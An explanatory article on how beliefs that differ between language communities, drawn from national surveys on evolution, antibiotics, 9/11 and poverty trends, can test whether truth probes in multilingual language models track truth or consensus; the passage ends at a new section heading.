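# Using beliefs that differ between languages to separate truth from consensus in multilingual language models

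## How beliefs that differ by language can separate truth from consensus

A truth probe is a small classifier that sorts true statements from false ones by reading the internal state of a large language model, which is usually trained on text in many languages. Researchers have built truth probes since about 2022, partly in the hope of using a model's internal state to judge its answers when nobody can verify them. The probes often score well, but it is less clear what they detect, because nearly every true statement in the usual test sets is also one that most people would assert. A probe that detected popular agreement instead of truth would score almost as well on these tests, but it would fail on questions where the popular answer is wrong, which is where people most want a probe.

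Beliefs that differ between language communities offer a way to separate truth from consensus. Some claims have a settled answer that most speakers of one language accept and most speakers of another reject. Translating such a claim changes how widely it is believed among speakers of the language, but not whether it is true. If the probe's score changes with local opinion, the probe is at least partly measuring opinion. A score that stays the same across languages is weaker evidence than it may seem that the probe is measuring truth.

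### Activations, probes and truth directions

A model given the sentence "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) most closely examines a version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, that has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Researchers usually read the activation at the end of the sentence, because the model doesn't have access to every word until then.

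To make a probe, researchers run a few hundred or a few thousand labelled sentences through the model, record the activation for each, and fit a classifier that predicts the label. Most truth probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, which is meant to be high for true sentences and low for false ones. The weights form a vector with 4,096 entries, so they define a direction in the same space as the activations, called the truth direction. If the probe works, "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" lies further along this direction than "The city of Hanoi is in Poland".

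The best-known early evidence for such directions comes from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studied the LLaMA-2 models. They compute the truth direction by subtracting the average activation of false sentences from that of true ones, which is simpler than fitting a classifier. Directions found on one kind of sentence, such as those about cities and their countries, often, but not always, worked on others, such as translations of Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false sentences separated along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along a common direction.

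They also gave a model the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. Partway through the computation, they replaced an activation at the end of the sentence with the one recorded for "The city of Toronto is in Canada". The model's answer moved toward "true", so the model makes some use of the information stored at that position.

Later work has mostly strengthened this picture for large models. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found that probes in large models respond strongly to truth, that pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changes the model's behaviour, and that probes trained on varied data find directions that hold across subject areas, though logical coherence was only moderate. It is now fairly well established that some direction matches a dataset's truth labels (the values "true" and "false"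 assigned to its statements), but it is harder to determine what else matches those labels.

### Why ordinary datasets cannot tell truth from agreement

Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements so that the probe would not fail merely because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. As a result, truth and agreement coincide on every statement. For example, it is true that Tokyo is in Japan, and people write this far more often than they deny it.

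Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe trained to predict labels can learn any property that matches them. They compare this to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and then calls a cow on a beach a camel. They list properties that would have fit the labels as well as truth on the datasets then in use, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or believed by most Westerners".

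They also had an experimental reason to worry. At the model's last layer, a probe classified ordinary scientific statements with 83 percent accuracy. A probe trained without negated statements got only 41 percent, worse than guessing, on the same kind of statement with a "not" inserted. Adding the un-negated originals and several hundred other negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy only to 53 percent.

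Better data can rule out some of the properties a probe might detect instead of truth. Negation is one example, and Marks and Tegmark included negated sentences for that reason. They also ruled out another, the probability of the text. For their sentences about cities, truth and the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text correlated at 0.85, so a probe could have passed by detecting likely wording. For the negated sentences the correlation was −0.63, because the model still rates "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both sets therefore detects more than probability.

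Negation does not separate truth from agreement, however. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses both its truth and whether people accept it. For example, everyone who thinks Paris is in France rejects the statement that it isn't. The negation test therefore rules out one rival explanation but not agreement.

Labelling also makes truth hard to separate from consensus, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, because researchers can confidently label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and people tend to agree about those statements. Removing the labels does not solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. But the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed" also add up to one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges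 with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the method's consistency requirement, and found in experiments that it picks up whichever feature is most prominent. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore hold that neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to identify a model's belief.

Some researchers who use probes say that they have not solved this problem. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, acknowledge that a model's hypothetical beliefs are hard to separate from commonly held ones, and consider their results valuable regardless of whose beliefs they are. That position is fair for their question, which is how a preceding sentence changes a probe's output. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to statements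 that people of earlier eras believed, and acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood.

Philosophers of mind met the same problem long before language models. According to a causal theory of content, a state in someone's head is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the standard objection, which Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. A fox in bad light can cause the same state, so it is unclear why the state means "dog" and is sometimes wrong, rather than "dog or fox" and always right. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the objection to neural networks and argue that covariation alone cannot determine what an internal state represents. The problem is difficult for truth probes because the two candidate causes, truth and agreement, almost always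 occur together, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. One response, which Landau and Keren favour, is to examine how the rest of the system uses the state. This helps show that a direction matters to the model. But pushing activations along a direction that blended truth with agreement would also change the model's verdicts, so interventions on undisputed facts don't resolve the ambiguity. Cases where one cause is present without the other would reduce the ambiguity.

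### Asking about one statement in two languages

What is true and what sounds true can also differ within a single language. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of worked examples in which what sounds true is true, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. They then tested the models on statements where the two differ, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury," which is true but sounds false. They judged the models by their answers, without a probe, and repeated the test on snapshots saved during training. Performance swung sharply from one snapshot to another, so a finding that a model follows truth or plausibility may hold only for that model at that stage of training.

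The weakness of a test like this is that it compares different statements. The one about Mercury differs from the one about the Eiffel Tower in subject, difficulty and much else besides how it sounds. A multilingual model allows a tighter comparison, because the experimenter can hold the statement fixed and change the community. The material is a set of consensus-divergent items: statements with one truth value that people in one language community widely believe and people in another widely reject. Suppose a probe's score has the following form, for statement i in prompt language l:

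score(i, l) = a × truth(i) + b × local consensus(i, l) + offset(l) + noise(i, l)

Here truth(i) is 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false. It does not depend on the language l, because translating a statement doesn't change whether it is true. Local consensus(i, l) is the share of speakers of l who accept the statement, from 0 to 1. The offset is anything that raises or lowers every score in a language by the same amount, and the noise is the remaining variation in the scores. The experiment is designed to estimate a and b, the coefficients on truth and local consensus. A probe that tracks only truth has b = 0, and one that tracks only local consensus has a = 0.

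Now take one statement and subtract its score in language B from its score in language A. The truth term is the same in both, so it cancels:

score(i, A) − score(i, B) = b × [local consensus(i, A) − local consensus(i, B)] + offset(A) − offset(B) + noise

Anything else about the statement that survives translation also cancels, including its subject matter and the obscurity of the names. This leaves b times the difference in belief, which a survey can measure, plus the gap between the two offsets. Statements on which both communities agree give that gap directly, because their belief difference is zero. Alternatively, the experimenter can pair a statement that A accepts and B rejects with one that B accepts and A rejects. Subtracting one statement's between-language difference from the other's removes the offset gap, which has the same sign in both.

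This subtraction cannot estimate a, because a statement's truth does not change when it is translated. Estimating a requires comparing a true and a false statement that the same share of a language's speakers believe, say a tenth. The peculiarities of the two statements no longer cancel, so for a given number of items, the estimate of a will usually be less reliable than the estimate of b. Undisputed facts don't help, because the gap between a truth that everybody accepts and a falsehood that everybody rejects is a + b, and a and b cannot be separated from their sum alone.

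An invented example shows how much an ordinary test can miss. In two imaginary communities, 90 percent of the speakers of language A and 10 percent of the speakers of language B believe the true statement that the river Orlo is longer than the river Senn. Only 10 percent in A but 90 percent in B believe the false statement that the lighthouse at Marrow is older than the one at Tessel. Across the two languages, these statements cover all four combinations of true or false and believed or disbelieved by most speakers. The table gives noise-free scores for three imaginary probes, with an offset of −1.2 in A and −1.6 in B. A score above zero means the probe classifies the statement as true.

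| Statement and prompt language | Speakers who believe it | Truth only (a = 3, b = 0) | Local consensus only (a = 0, b = 3) | Mixture (a = 1, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River (true), asked in A | 90% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| River (true), asked in B | 10% | 1.4 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Lighthouse (false), asked in A | 10% | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Lighthouse (false), asked in B | 90% | −1.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

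Someone who tested only in language A would find three good probes with nearly the same scores. On undisputed facts, all three give identical scores because a + b is 3 for each. An accepted truth gets 1.8 in A and 1.4 in B, and a rejected falsehood gets −1.2 in A and −1.6 in B. The difference between the probes becomes clear on the disputed pair in language B, where the mixture ranks the false statement above the true one.

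The weights of the mixture can be recovered from its four scores. The true statement leads the false one by 2.6 in A and trails it by 0.6 in B. Belief favours the true statement by 0.8 in A and the false one by 0.8 in B, so averaging the two gaps cancels belief and gives the weight on truth, a = (2.6 − 0.6) / 2 = 1. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels truth and gives the weight on belief, b = (2.6 + 0.6) / 1.6 = 2. Using the river statement alone would overestimate b. Its score drops by 2.0 between A and B, and dividing that by the 0.8 difference in belief gives 2.5, which is too high because part of the drop comes from the offset between the languages.

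Researchers can make the result easier to read by rescaling the scores in each language so that undisputed falsehoods score 0 and undisputed truths score 1. On that scale, the river statement, asked in B, scores 1 with the truth-only probe, 0.1 with the consensus-only probe and 0.4 with the mixture. The equation assumes that a is the same in every language, but it may not be. If a probe separates truth from falsehood less sharply in B, a true statement will score lower there regardless of what people believe, and researchers could mistake that drop for an effect of consensus. Rescaling each language by its own undisputed facts also removes this drop.

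A close precedent uses invented people in place of languages. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They trained probes in Alice's contexts, where the model's output is also the correct answer, and tested them in Bob's, using only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. On these questions, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe's ranking perfectly matches Alice's answers, and 0 means that it perfectly matches Bob's.

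The probes mostly kept matching Alice's answers, and the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Probes on middle layers did this more reliably than those on later layers, which sometimes matched the model's output instead. Researchers comparing languages should expect the same problem, since the model's stated verdict may change with the prompt language, and a late-layer probe may change with it while the middle layers do not. The analogy is limited because Bob's errors came from briefly fine-tuning a model that already held the right answers, whereas a belief that prevails in one language has been in the training text from the start.

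The design also depends on two assumptions unrelated to probes. The first is that the translations make the same claim. The German word "Billion" means a million million, so translating the English "billion" as "Billion" can change a statement's truth value, and then the truth term no longer cancels. The second is that each language corresponds to one community. Survey results are usually national, but Spanish and English text comes from many countries, so the share of believers in one country may poorly reflect the views in the model's training text.

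### Consensus pooled across languages

Suppose the experiment is done well and b comes out at zero. The probe gives each statement the same score in every language, and it is tempting to conclude that it reads truth. But it may follow the answer that prevails across the model's whole training text, in which English often dominates. This pooled consensus, like truth, is one value per statement and does not change with the prompt language. Adding it to the equation makes the problem plain:

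score(i, l) = a × truth(i) + b × local consensus(i, l) + g × pooled consensus(i) + offset(l) + noise(i, l)

Subtracting one language from another now cancels two terms, and we can't tell from the estimate of b how the rest divides between a and g.

In the example of the rivers and lighthouses, suppose language A supplies nine tenths of the training text. If text mirrors belief, the pooled share in favour of the true river statement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the share in favour of the false lighthouse statement is 0.18. A probe with a = 0, b = 0, g = 5 and an offset of −2.5 scores the river statement at 1.6 and the lighthouse statement at −1.6 in both languages. This probe has no sensitivity to truth, but it looks like an excellent truth probe, unaffected by what speakers of B believe, because its scores match what most speakers of A believe, and they happen to be right about both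 statements.

The remedy is to include statements about which the dominant community is wrong: truths that most speakers of A reject and most speakers of B accept, and falsehoods with the reverse pattern. The pooled-consensus probe misclassifies these statements in both languages, scoring the truth −1.6 and the falsehood 1.6, while a truth probe still classifies them correctly. For a model trained mainly on English, the set therefore needs false beliefs that are common among English speakers but not among speakers of another language. Without them, a study can show only that a probe ignores local opinion in smaller languages. Misconceptions that both communities hold, like those in the TruthfulQA benchmark, also separate truth from consensus, but they do not distinguish local consensus from pooled consensus.

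How much weight the pooled reading deserves depends partly on how truth directions arise in training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model that developed one. Each training example named a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and its attribute. The attributes were either both correct or both random. A model that represents whether the first pairing is correct can predict the second attribute better, so training favors that representation, and a direction separating true from false contexts appears. Here "true" just means that the attribute is the one that usually goes with the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise describe the truth that earlier probing work had found in full-size models as consistency with the majority of training examples.

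The mechanism requires falsehoods to occur together, and in news text they do, at least mildly. Two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. It is less clear what the mechanism predicts for a multilingual model. A text that repeats one locally accepted error may well repeat another, and its language is a strong clue to which errors to expect. Training could then reward a model for tracking local opinion as readily as for tracking the majority view across all languages.

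Frequency in the training data may not be the only thing that determines which answer a model favors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main series gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability, compared with the 50 percent that matching frequencies would give. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, this advantage vanished, and the correct share lay between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to the length of the solutions and draws no conclusion from it, and also reports that models did favor the correct solutions over one false rule that was built differently. A belief shared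 by a nation is more like a consistent rule than random error, because everyone gives the same wrong answer. Since Krestnikov studied small models doing mathematics, and looked at their outputs rather than their activations, the results only suggest that training on its own is poor at filtering out the errors that a consensus-divergent set contains.

A result in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) counts against the view that models represent only a pooled consensus. On TruthfulQA, where the model's output tends to repeat the misconception, supervised probes score 0.80 to 0.94, while methods based on the output score 0.44 to 0.64. The activations therefore contain information about which answer is correct even when the model outputs the popular error. This result doesn't show whether a probe trained only on undisputed facts would find the same signal.

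Pooled consensus is also hard to measure, because it depends on what the training text asserts, while surveys record what people think. A myth that nobody believes any more can fill thousands of pages of debunking, and a belief that everyone shares may hardly appear in print. Outsiders can only guess at the pooled consensus for a closed model. But OLMo3 and Apertus, the two models that Wen and colleagues study, come with their full training data, so a researcher could count how often each version of a claim occurs in each language. This would be slow, but it would replace the least reliable number in the equation with an observed one.

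### Same scores, moving scores, or a different direction

Before looking at disputed claims, a researcher has to check that the probe works across languages. This is done by training it on undisputed facts in one language and measuring its transfer, or how well it tells true from false on undisputed facts in another. A high AUROC means the two languages share a truth direction, at least for easy statements. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks statements, so it isn't affected by a language offset, which shifts all of a language's scores by the same amount. That shift alone can sharply lower accuracy at a fixed threshold.

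If the direction is shared, scores on the disputed items may stay the same across languages once offsets are removed, or they may move with local belief. The first result rules out local consensus but leaves both truth and pooled consensus possible, and claims that the dominant community gets wrong can be used to distinguish them. In the second, a claim scores higher in the language whose speakers accept it. This pattern, which b measures, is direct evidence that the probe responds to opinion. A probe seldom responds only to truth or only to local belief. It can respond to both, as the mixture in the table illustrates, so the useful finding is the proportion.

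The remaining possibility is that the direction changes between languages. For example, a probe trained in English might fail in Korean, while a new probe trained on Korean activations works well but finds a different direction. Directions change for many reasons unrelated to what anyone believes, so this result alone would not show that the model holds a separate "truth" for each community.

Some of those reasons apply within a single language. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer. In Llama, probes trained on plain city sentences were almost perfect from layer 8, but at that layer they classified the negated versions almost exactly backwards, and they recovered only in the middle layers. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement gave a direction with low similarity to the original, and probes trained without the question did not work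 well on prompts that included it. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without a passage as context. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and moved closer in the middle layers, but never fully aligned. If an English question or passage can change the direction, a change of language might too.

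Probe transfer between languages can also weaken for reasons unrelated to belief. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes to detect faulty subject–verb agreement in seventeen languages. Transfer fell as the syntactic distance between languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66. Differences in belief can't explain this result because subject–verb agreement is a matter of grammar. In four of the languages, the probe performed at or below chance even in the language it was trained on, so there was nothing to transfer. A study of truth probes has to rule out that failure before drawing any conclusions about belief.

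Sometimes language models represent much the same content in different languages, only along different axes. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) took models trained separately, each on a single language, and used parallel sentences to fit a rotation between their activations. The rotation transferred factual concepts from one model to another with success rates of 66 to 85 percent, compared with 76 to 98 percent for transfers within the same model. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, report a similar rotation and shift between languages inside one model.

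Still, the direction need not change between languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a single direction for negation from English and used it to switch sentences between affirmative and negative in all four languages tested. Depending on the model and language, this removed a negation in 77 to 99 percent of cases and added one in 48 to 100 percent. Languages can therefore share a direction for an abstract property of a sentence. They may or may not share one for truth, and the answer could differ between models or layers.

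A lower probe score in one language is just as ambiguous. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple inputs, such as the wording alone, already predict, and the ceiling is the best that the full input could predict. In a controlled statistical task, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling also fell, and the probe's share of the range between floor and ceiling rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, but the model's representation was no worse. Garg also rechecked four well-known probing studies, one of them on truth, and found that some of their claims hold up against a floor computed from the text, while others are largely explained by it. The floor matters particularly for disputed claims, because if most of the false statements in a set favour one country's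 heroes, a classifier that sees only the names can score well.

If the direction changes between languages, researchers can still run the test. They can train a separate probe in each language on undisputed facts only, or use parallel sentences unrelated to the dispute to rotate one language's activations onto the other's. Both methods must exclude the disputed claims from the fitting, since a probe trained on them with their truth labels may have learned to correct for local opinion. Researchers then put each language's scores on its own 0-to-1 scale and check, as before, whether a true statement that the local community rejects still scores like other true statements in that language or shifts toward the false ones.

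## Settled facts that national publics answer differently

The test needs real claims in place of those about invented rivers and lighthouses. National opinion surveys are the obvious source, but few claims both have a settled answer and draw different responses from different national publics.

The best single source is Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In September and October 2024 it asked 34,207 people in 35 countries, in their mother tongues, whether each of ten statements about science was true or false. They could also answer "don't know". According to the European Commission's *European citizens’ knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), 67 percent of EU citizens correctly accepted that "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". The share was 88 percent in Sweden, 46 percent in Slovakia and, outside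 the EU, 39 percent in Türkiye. Countries differed at least as sharply on three false statements: that antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, that commercial interests are hiding a cure for cancer, and that climate change comes mostly from natural cycles.

National publics disagree about who was responsible for the September 11 attacks. WorldPublicOpinion.org's *International Poll* (2008) asked 16,063 people in 17 nations, "Who do you think was behind the 9/11 attacks?" and let them answer in their own words. In Germany 64 percent named al-Qaeda, compared with 11 percent in Jordan. In Egypt 43 percent named Israel, and in Turkey 36 percent named the US government.

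On all five of these claims, most British respondents gave the right answer, so the set still lacks a claim that English speakers get wrong. Ipsos' *Perils of Perception* (2017), a survey for the Gates Foundation in 28 countries, provides one. Ipsos asked whether the proportion of the world's population living in extreme poverty had increased or decreased over the last 20 years. In the United States, 51 percent said it had increased and 15 percent said it had decreased, while in China the figures were 21 and 49 percent. The Chinese respondents were closer to the truth, since the share fell from 29.5 percent in 1997 to 9.1 percent in 2017, according to Gapminder's *In the last 20 years, the proportion of the world’s population living…*. Our World in Data's *Wrong about the world* adds that it fell whichever poverty line one uses, so the truth label doesn't depend on the definition of extreme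 poverty.

The table gives the share of all respondents, including those with no opinion, who answered correctly.

| Statement | Truth | English-speaking public | A public that did better | A public that did worse | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans developed from earlier species of animals | True | UK 78% | Sweden 88% | Türkiye 39% | 2024 |
| Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria | False | UK 51% | Sweden 81% | Greece 23% | 2024 |
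| A cure for cancer exists but commercial interests hide it | False | UK 57% | Sweden 86% | Bulgaria 25% | 2024 |
| Climate change is mostly caused by natural cycles | False | UK 58% | Finland 80% | Türkiye 34% | 2024 |
| Al-Qaeda was behind the September 11 attacks | True | Britain 57% | Germany 64% | Jordan 11% | 2008 |
| The share of people in extreme poverty fell between 1997 and 2017 | True | US 15%, Britain 21% | China 49% | France 9% | 2017 |

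Turkish is useful because its speakers mostly reject a truth about evolution and mostly accept a falsehood about the climate. This helps fill the four combinations of truth and belief that the design requires. False beliefs that are common among English speakers are harder to find. For example, Ipsos also asked what share of the world's one-year-olds had been vaccinated against some disease, and the average British guess was about 31 percent, when the correct answer was 85 percent. But the publics that came closest, in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, do much of their writing in French or English, so it is hard to find a language in which the right answer is the common one.

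Some better-known candidates are unsuitable. South Carolina Public Radio's *South Korea's Quirky Notions About Electric Fans* (2015) reports that many older South Koreans think it dangerous to sleep with a fan on, but "many" can't be used in an equation. The claim "vaccines are safe" doesn't specify which vaccines or how safe, and few surveys ask about the narrower claim a researcher would need.

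### From a survey figure to a pair of prompts

The prompt for the poverty claim should include dates, because Ipsos asked about "the last 20 years", and the truth of that wording would depend on which year the model treats as the present. In English it could be "The share of the world's population living in extreme poverty was lower in 2017 than in 1997." Replacing "lower" with "higher" gives a false statement of the same length on the same subject. The Chinese version is "2017年极端贫困人口占世界人口的比例低于1997年。", and replacing 低于 with 高于 makes it false. The translation has to keep 比例 ("share"), because 人数 ("number of people") would make it a different claim, which Ipsos did not ask about.

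The consensus values are the percentages of respondents with an opinion who were right. About a third of respondents in the United States, Britain and China had no opinion. Leaving them out is reasonable if people with no view on poverty trends seldom write about them. Among Americans with a view, 15 out of 66, or 23 percent, were right. The same calculation gives 33 percent for Britain, 31 for Australia and 26 for Canada, an average of 28 percent for English. The figure for China is 70 percent.

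These values give predictions on the scale from 0 (undisputed falsehoods) to 1 (undisputed truths). The pooled consensus is calculated by again assuming that text reflects belief and that nine tenths of the text is in the dominant language, here English.

| What the probe follows | English, "lower" (true) | English, "higher" (false) | Chinese, "lower" (true) | Chinese, "higher" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
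| Truth | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Local consensus | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Pooled consensus | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| One third truth, two thirds local consensus | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Only the probe that follows the pooled consensus ranks the false statement above the true one in both languages. Belief differs by 0.42 between the two languages, compared with 0.8 in the invented example. With the same noise in the scores, a researcher would therefore need three to four times as many items like this one to estimate the effect of local consensus equally well.

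### How a survey figure can mislead

The wording of the question affects how many people answer it correctly. Ipsos asked the poverty question again in 2017, in 12 countries, this time offering the answers "almost doubled", "remained more or less the same" and "almost halved". According to Ipsos' *Mind the gap* (2018), only 9 percent of respondents in Great Britain and 5 percent in the United States answered correctly. Evidently, many people who would say that poverty had decreased would not say that it had almost halved.

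Americans' answers about evolution vary just as much with the way the question is asked. Pew Research Center (2020) asked people in 20 countries whether humans had evolved or had always existed in their present form, and a median of 74 percent chose evolution. Among Americans, 64 percent did, according to *Acceptance level of evolution in twenty countries* from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution. NCSE's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds* reports that 80 percent chose evolution in Pew's 2023–24 survey of American religion, which included the option that God guided or allowed it. An earlier Pew experiment suggests that the question format, rather than a change of mind, explains the 16-point rise. Pew randomly assigned respondents to different question formats. When a single question covered all the options,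 18 percent rejected human evolution, compared with nearly a third when Pew used two questions, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey exposes Americans’ complicated views on evolution and religion* (2019).

In Slovakia, the wording of the question may even determine which answer the majority gives. Eurobarometer found that 46 percent of people there accepted human evolution in 2024. The BBVA Foundation's *Study on scientific culture* (2024), which surveyed 27,068 people in Europe, the United States, Israel and Turkey, found 75 percent. That survey's alternative answer was that God created humans in more or less their current form, and its percentages leave out people who gave no answer. Sampling may also explain some of the difference. A researcher who took the consensus value from one survey and the prompt from the other could get the sign of the belief difference wrong. The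 safest prompt is the survey's own statement, in the translation that the interviewers used.

New translations can contain errors that a quick check would miss. If a translator translates "viruses" with an everyday word for germs, the statement about antibiotics becomes roughly true, because germs include bacteria.

Speakers of the same language can also answer differently from country to country, so it can be misleading to assume that each language has one public. Albanian is the main language of both Albania and Kosovo, yet 60 percent of people accept human evolution in Albania and 30 percent in Kosovo. On a question about poverty, 9 percent of people in France answered correctly, compared with 35 percent in Senegal, where French was also the official language at the time. The researcher could weight countries by how much text each one produces, but those weights would also be uncertain.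 This is less of a problem for languages with one dominant country, such as Turkish, Bulgarian or Polish.

A single country can also contain several publics. In the BBVA Foundation's data, 86 percent of the least religious Americans say that humans evolved from earlier animals, compared with 43 percent of the most religious, and both groups write in English. In Israel the figures are 66 and 8 percent. A national average is therefore weak evidence of what a model's training text contains, because that text depends on which group writes more about human origins and where. Turkish is again the better choice for this item, though not an ideal one, since 55 percent of the least religious Turks and 22 percent of the most religious accept evolution.

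Survey figures also go out of date. *Almost 40% of Poles don't believe humans evolved from animals* (Notes from Poland, 2025) reports that the share of Poles who reject human evolution rose from 27 percent in 2005 to 38 percent in 2024. The September 11 figures date from 2008, when many of the people who have since written about the attacks were children.

But an apparent change of opinion may come from a change in the survey method. The share of people who knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses fell between 2021 and 2024 by 31 points in Portugal, 29 in Czechia, 28 in Belgium, 21 in Ireland and 20 in the UK. In all five countries, the survey used web questionnaires in 2021 because of the pandemic and a different method in 2024, and the European Commission advises caution with such comparisons. People filling in a form at home can look things up, which may explain some of the fall. But changes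 of method can't explain every large swing. In Albania, which isn't on the Commission's list of countries where the method changed, the share who knew that the oxygen we breathe comes from plants rose from 52 to 93 percent in three years, and it is unlikely that so many people learned this in that time. Differences of 10 points between countries are probably too small to build an item on, but the 58-point gap between Sweden and Greece on antibiotics should survive errors of this size.

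The main worry with famous myths is debunking. English speakers have written a great deal about Korean fan death and faked Moon landings, usually to explain why the story is wrong, so survey figures on belief are a poor guide to the training text. Companies that train chatbots have also had good reason to make sure their models answer correctly about September 11 and climate change. Mundane claims, like the one about antibiotics, are less affected by these problems.

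### When a model does not know the fact

Respondents who give a wrong answer don't necessarily hold a false belief. In Eurobarometer, 36 percent of EU citizens accepted that lasers work by focusing sound waves and 19 percent didn't know. Few people probably had a firm opinion about this before the interviewer asked. The answers about September 11 look more like real beliefs. *International Poll* found that better-educated respondents were only slightly more likely to name al-Qaeda, while attitudes to the United States mattered more. Of those who saw American influence as positive, 59 percent named al-Qaeda, against 40 percent of those who saw it as negative. But 56 percent of Chinese respondents said they didn't know, so Chinese would be a poor choice of language for this item.

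Models have gaps in their knowledge too, and the gaps differ by language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces XNationQA, a benchmark of 49,280 multiple-choice questions about nine countries. It covers 1,760 wars, leaders, national parks and World Heritage sites, with each question phrased four ways in seven languages. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, located 93 percent of the heritage sites correctly in English but only 20 percent in Hindi, where guessing among the four options would get 25 percent. The model failed to produce in Hindi what it could produce in English, since Hindi speakers don't disagree about where the Taj Mahal is.

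This was common among the eight models, and they often did better in English than in the country's main language. Tanwar and colleagues also measured how much of a model's knowledge was available in every language. Of the heritage sites that Mixtral got right in at least one of the seven languages, it got 2 percent right in all seven. For GPT-4, the figure was 63 percent. Both models are now old, but newer ones still have this problem.

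*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 more recent models on 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 79.7 in French and 52.8 in Japanese. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French and 11.3 in Chinese, though it abstained 39 percent of the time overall, which lowered its scores. Each language has its own questions, and some sets are harder than others, so a model's scores in two languages don't measure its knowledge of the same facts.

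The two benchmarks seem to reveal different failures. In XNationQA, the model often has the fact but can't retrieve it from another language. In MSQA, the fact is often missing. Translating the questions into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5, and Chen and colleagues found direct English evidence for just 43 of the 913 non-English questions. A fact available in only one language is the bigger problem for the consensus test, because the same statement then scores differently in two languages, as it would if beliefs differed. Rescaling by undisputed facts doesn't remove this difference if the model knows those facts in both languages but the disputed fact in only one.

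The pattern of a model's wrong answers is better evidence than its stated confidence of whether it lacks a fact or has absorbed a local belief. Chen and colleagues found that most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they reported more than 90 percent confidence. A model that lacks a fact should scatter its errors or give different answers when asked repeatedly, whereas one that has absorbed a local belief should keep returning to the error that local people make. Researchers can't test this with XNationQA because its wrong options are random provinces and dates a few years off, which no particular community believes. They can test it with the September 11 question. If local opinion matters, the model's errors should lean towards naming Israel in Arabic and the US government in Turkish, which we would have no reason to expect from ignorance alone.

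For a probe, which scores one statement at a time, the two explanations can predict almost identical scores. In the table of predictions, the mixed probe scores the true English statement about poverty at 0.52 and the false one at 0.48. A pure truth probe would also score both at around 0.5 if the model had no information about whether poverty had fallen.

A second question from the same Ipsos survey can serve as a control. It asked whether child mortality in developing countries had risen or fallen over the same 20 years. It had fallen. About half of the respondents in the four English-speaking countries didn't know, but among those with a view, an average of 59 percent were right, compared with 28 percent on poverty. The two facts come from similar statistics and are probably about equally obscure to a model. If the mixed probe is responding to belief, the true statement about child mortality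 should score about 0.73 in English, well above the 0.52 for poverty. If the model is ignorant of development statistics in English, both statements should score near the middle of the scale.

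## Who invented the radio: rival national claims asked in twelve languages

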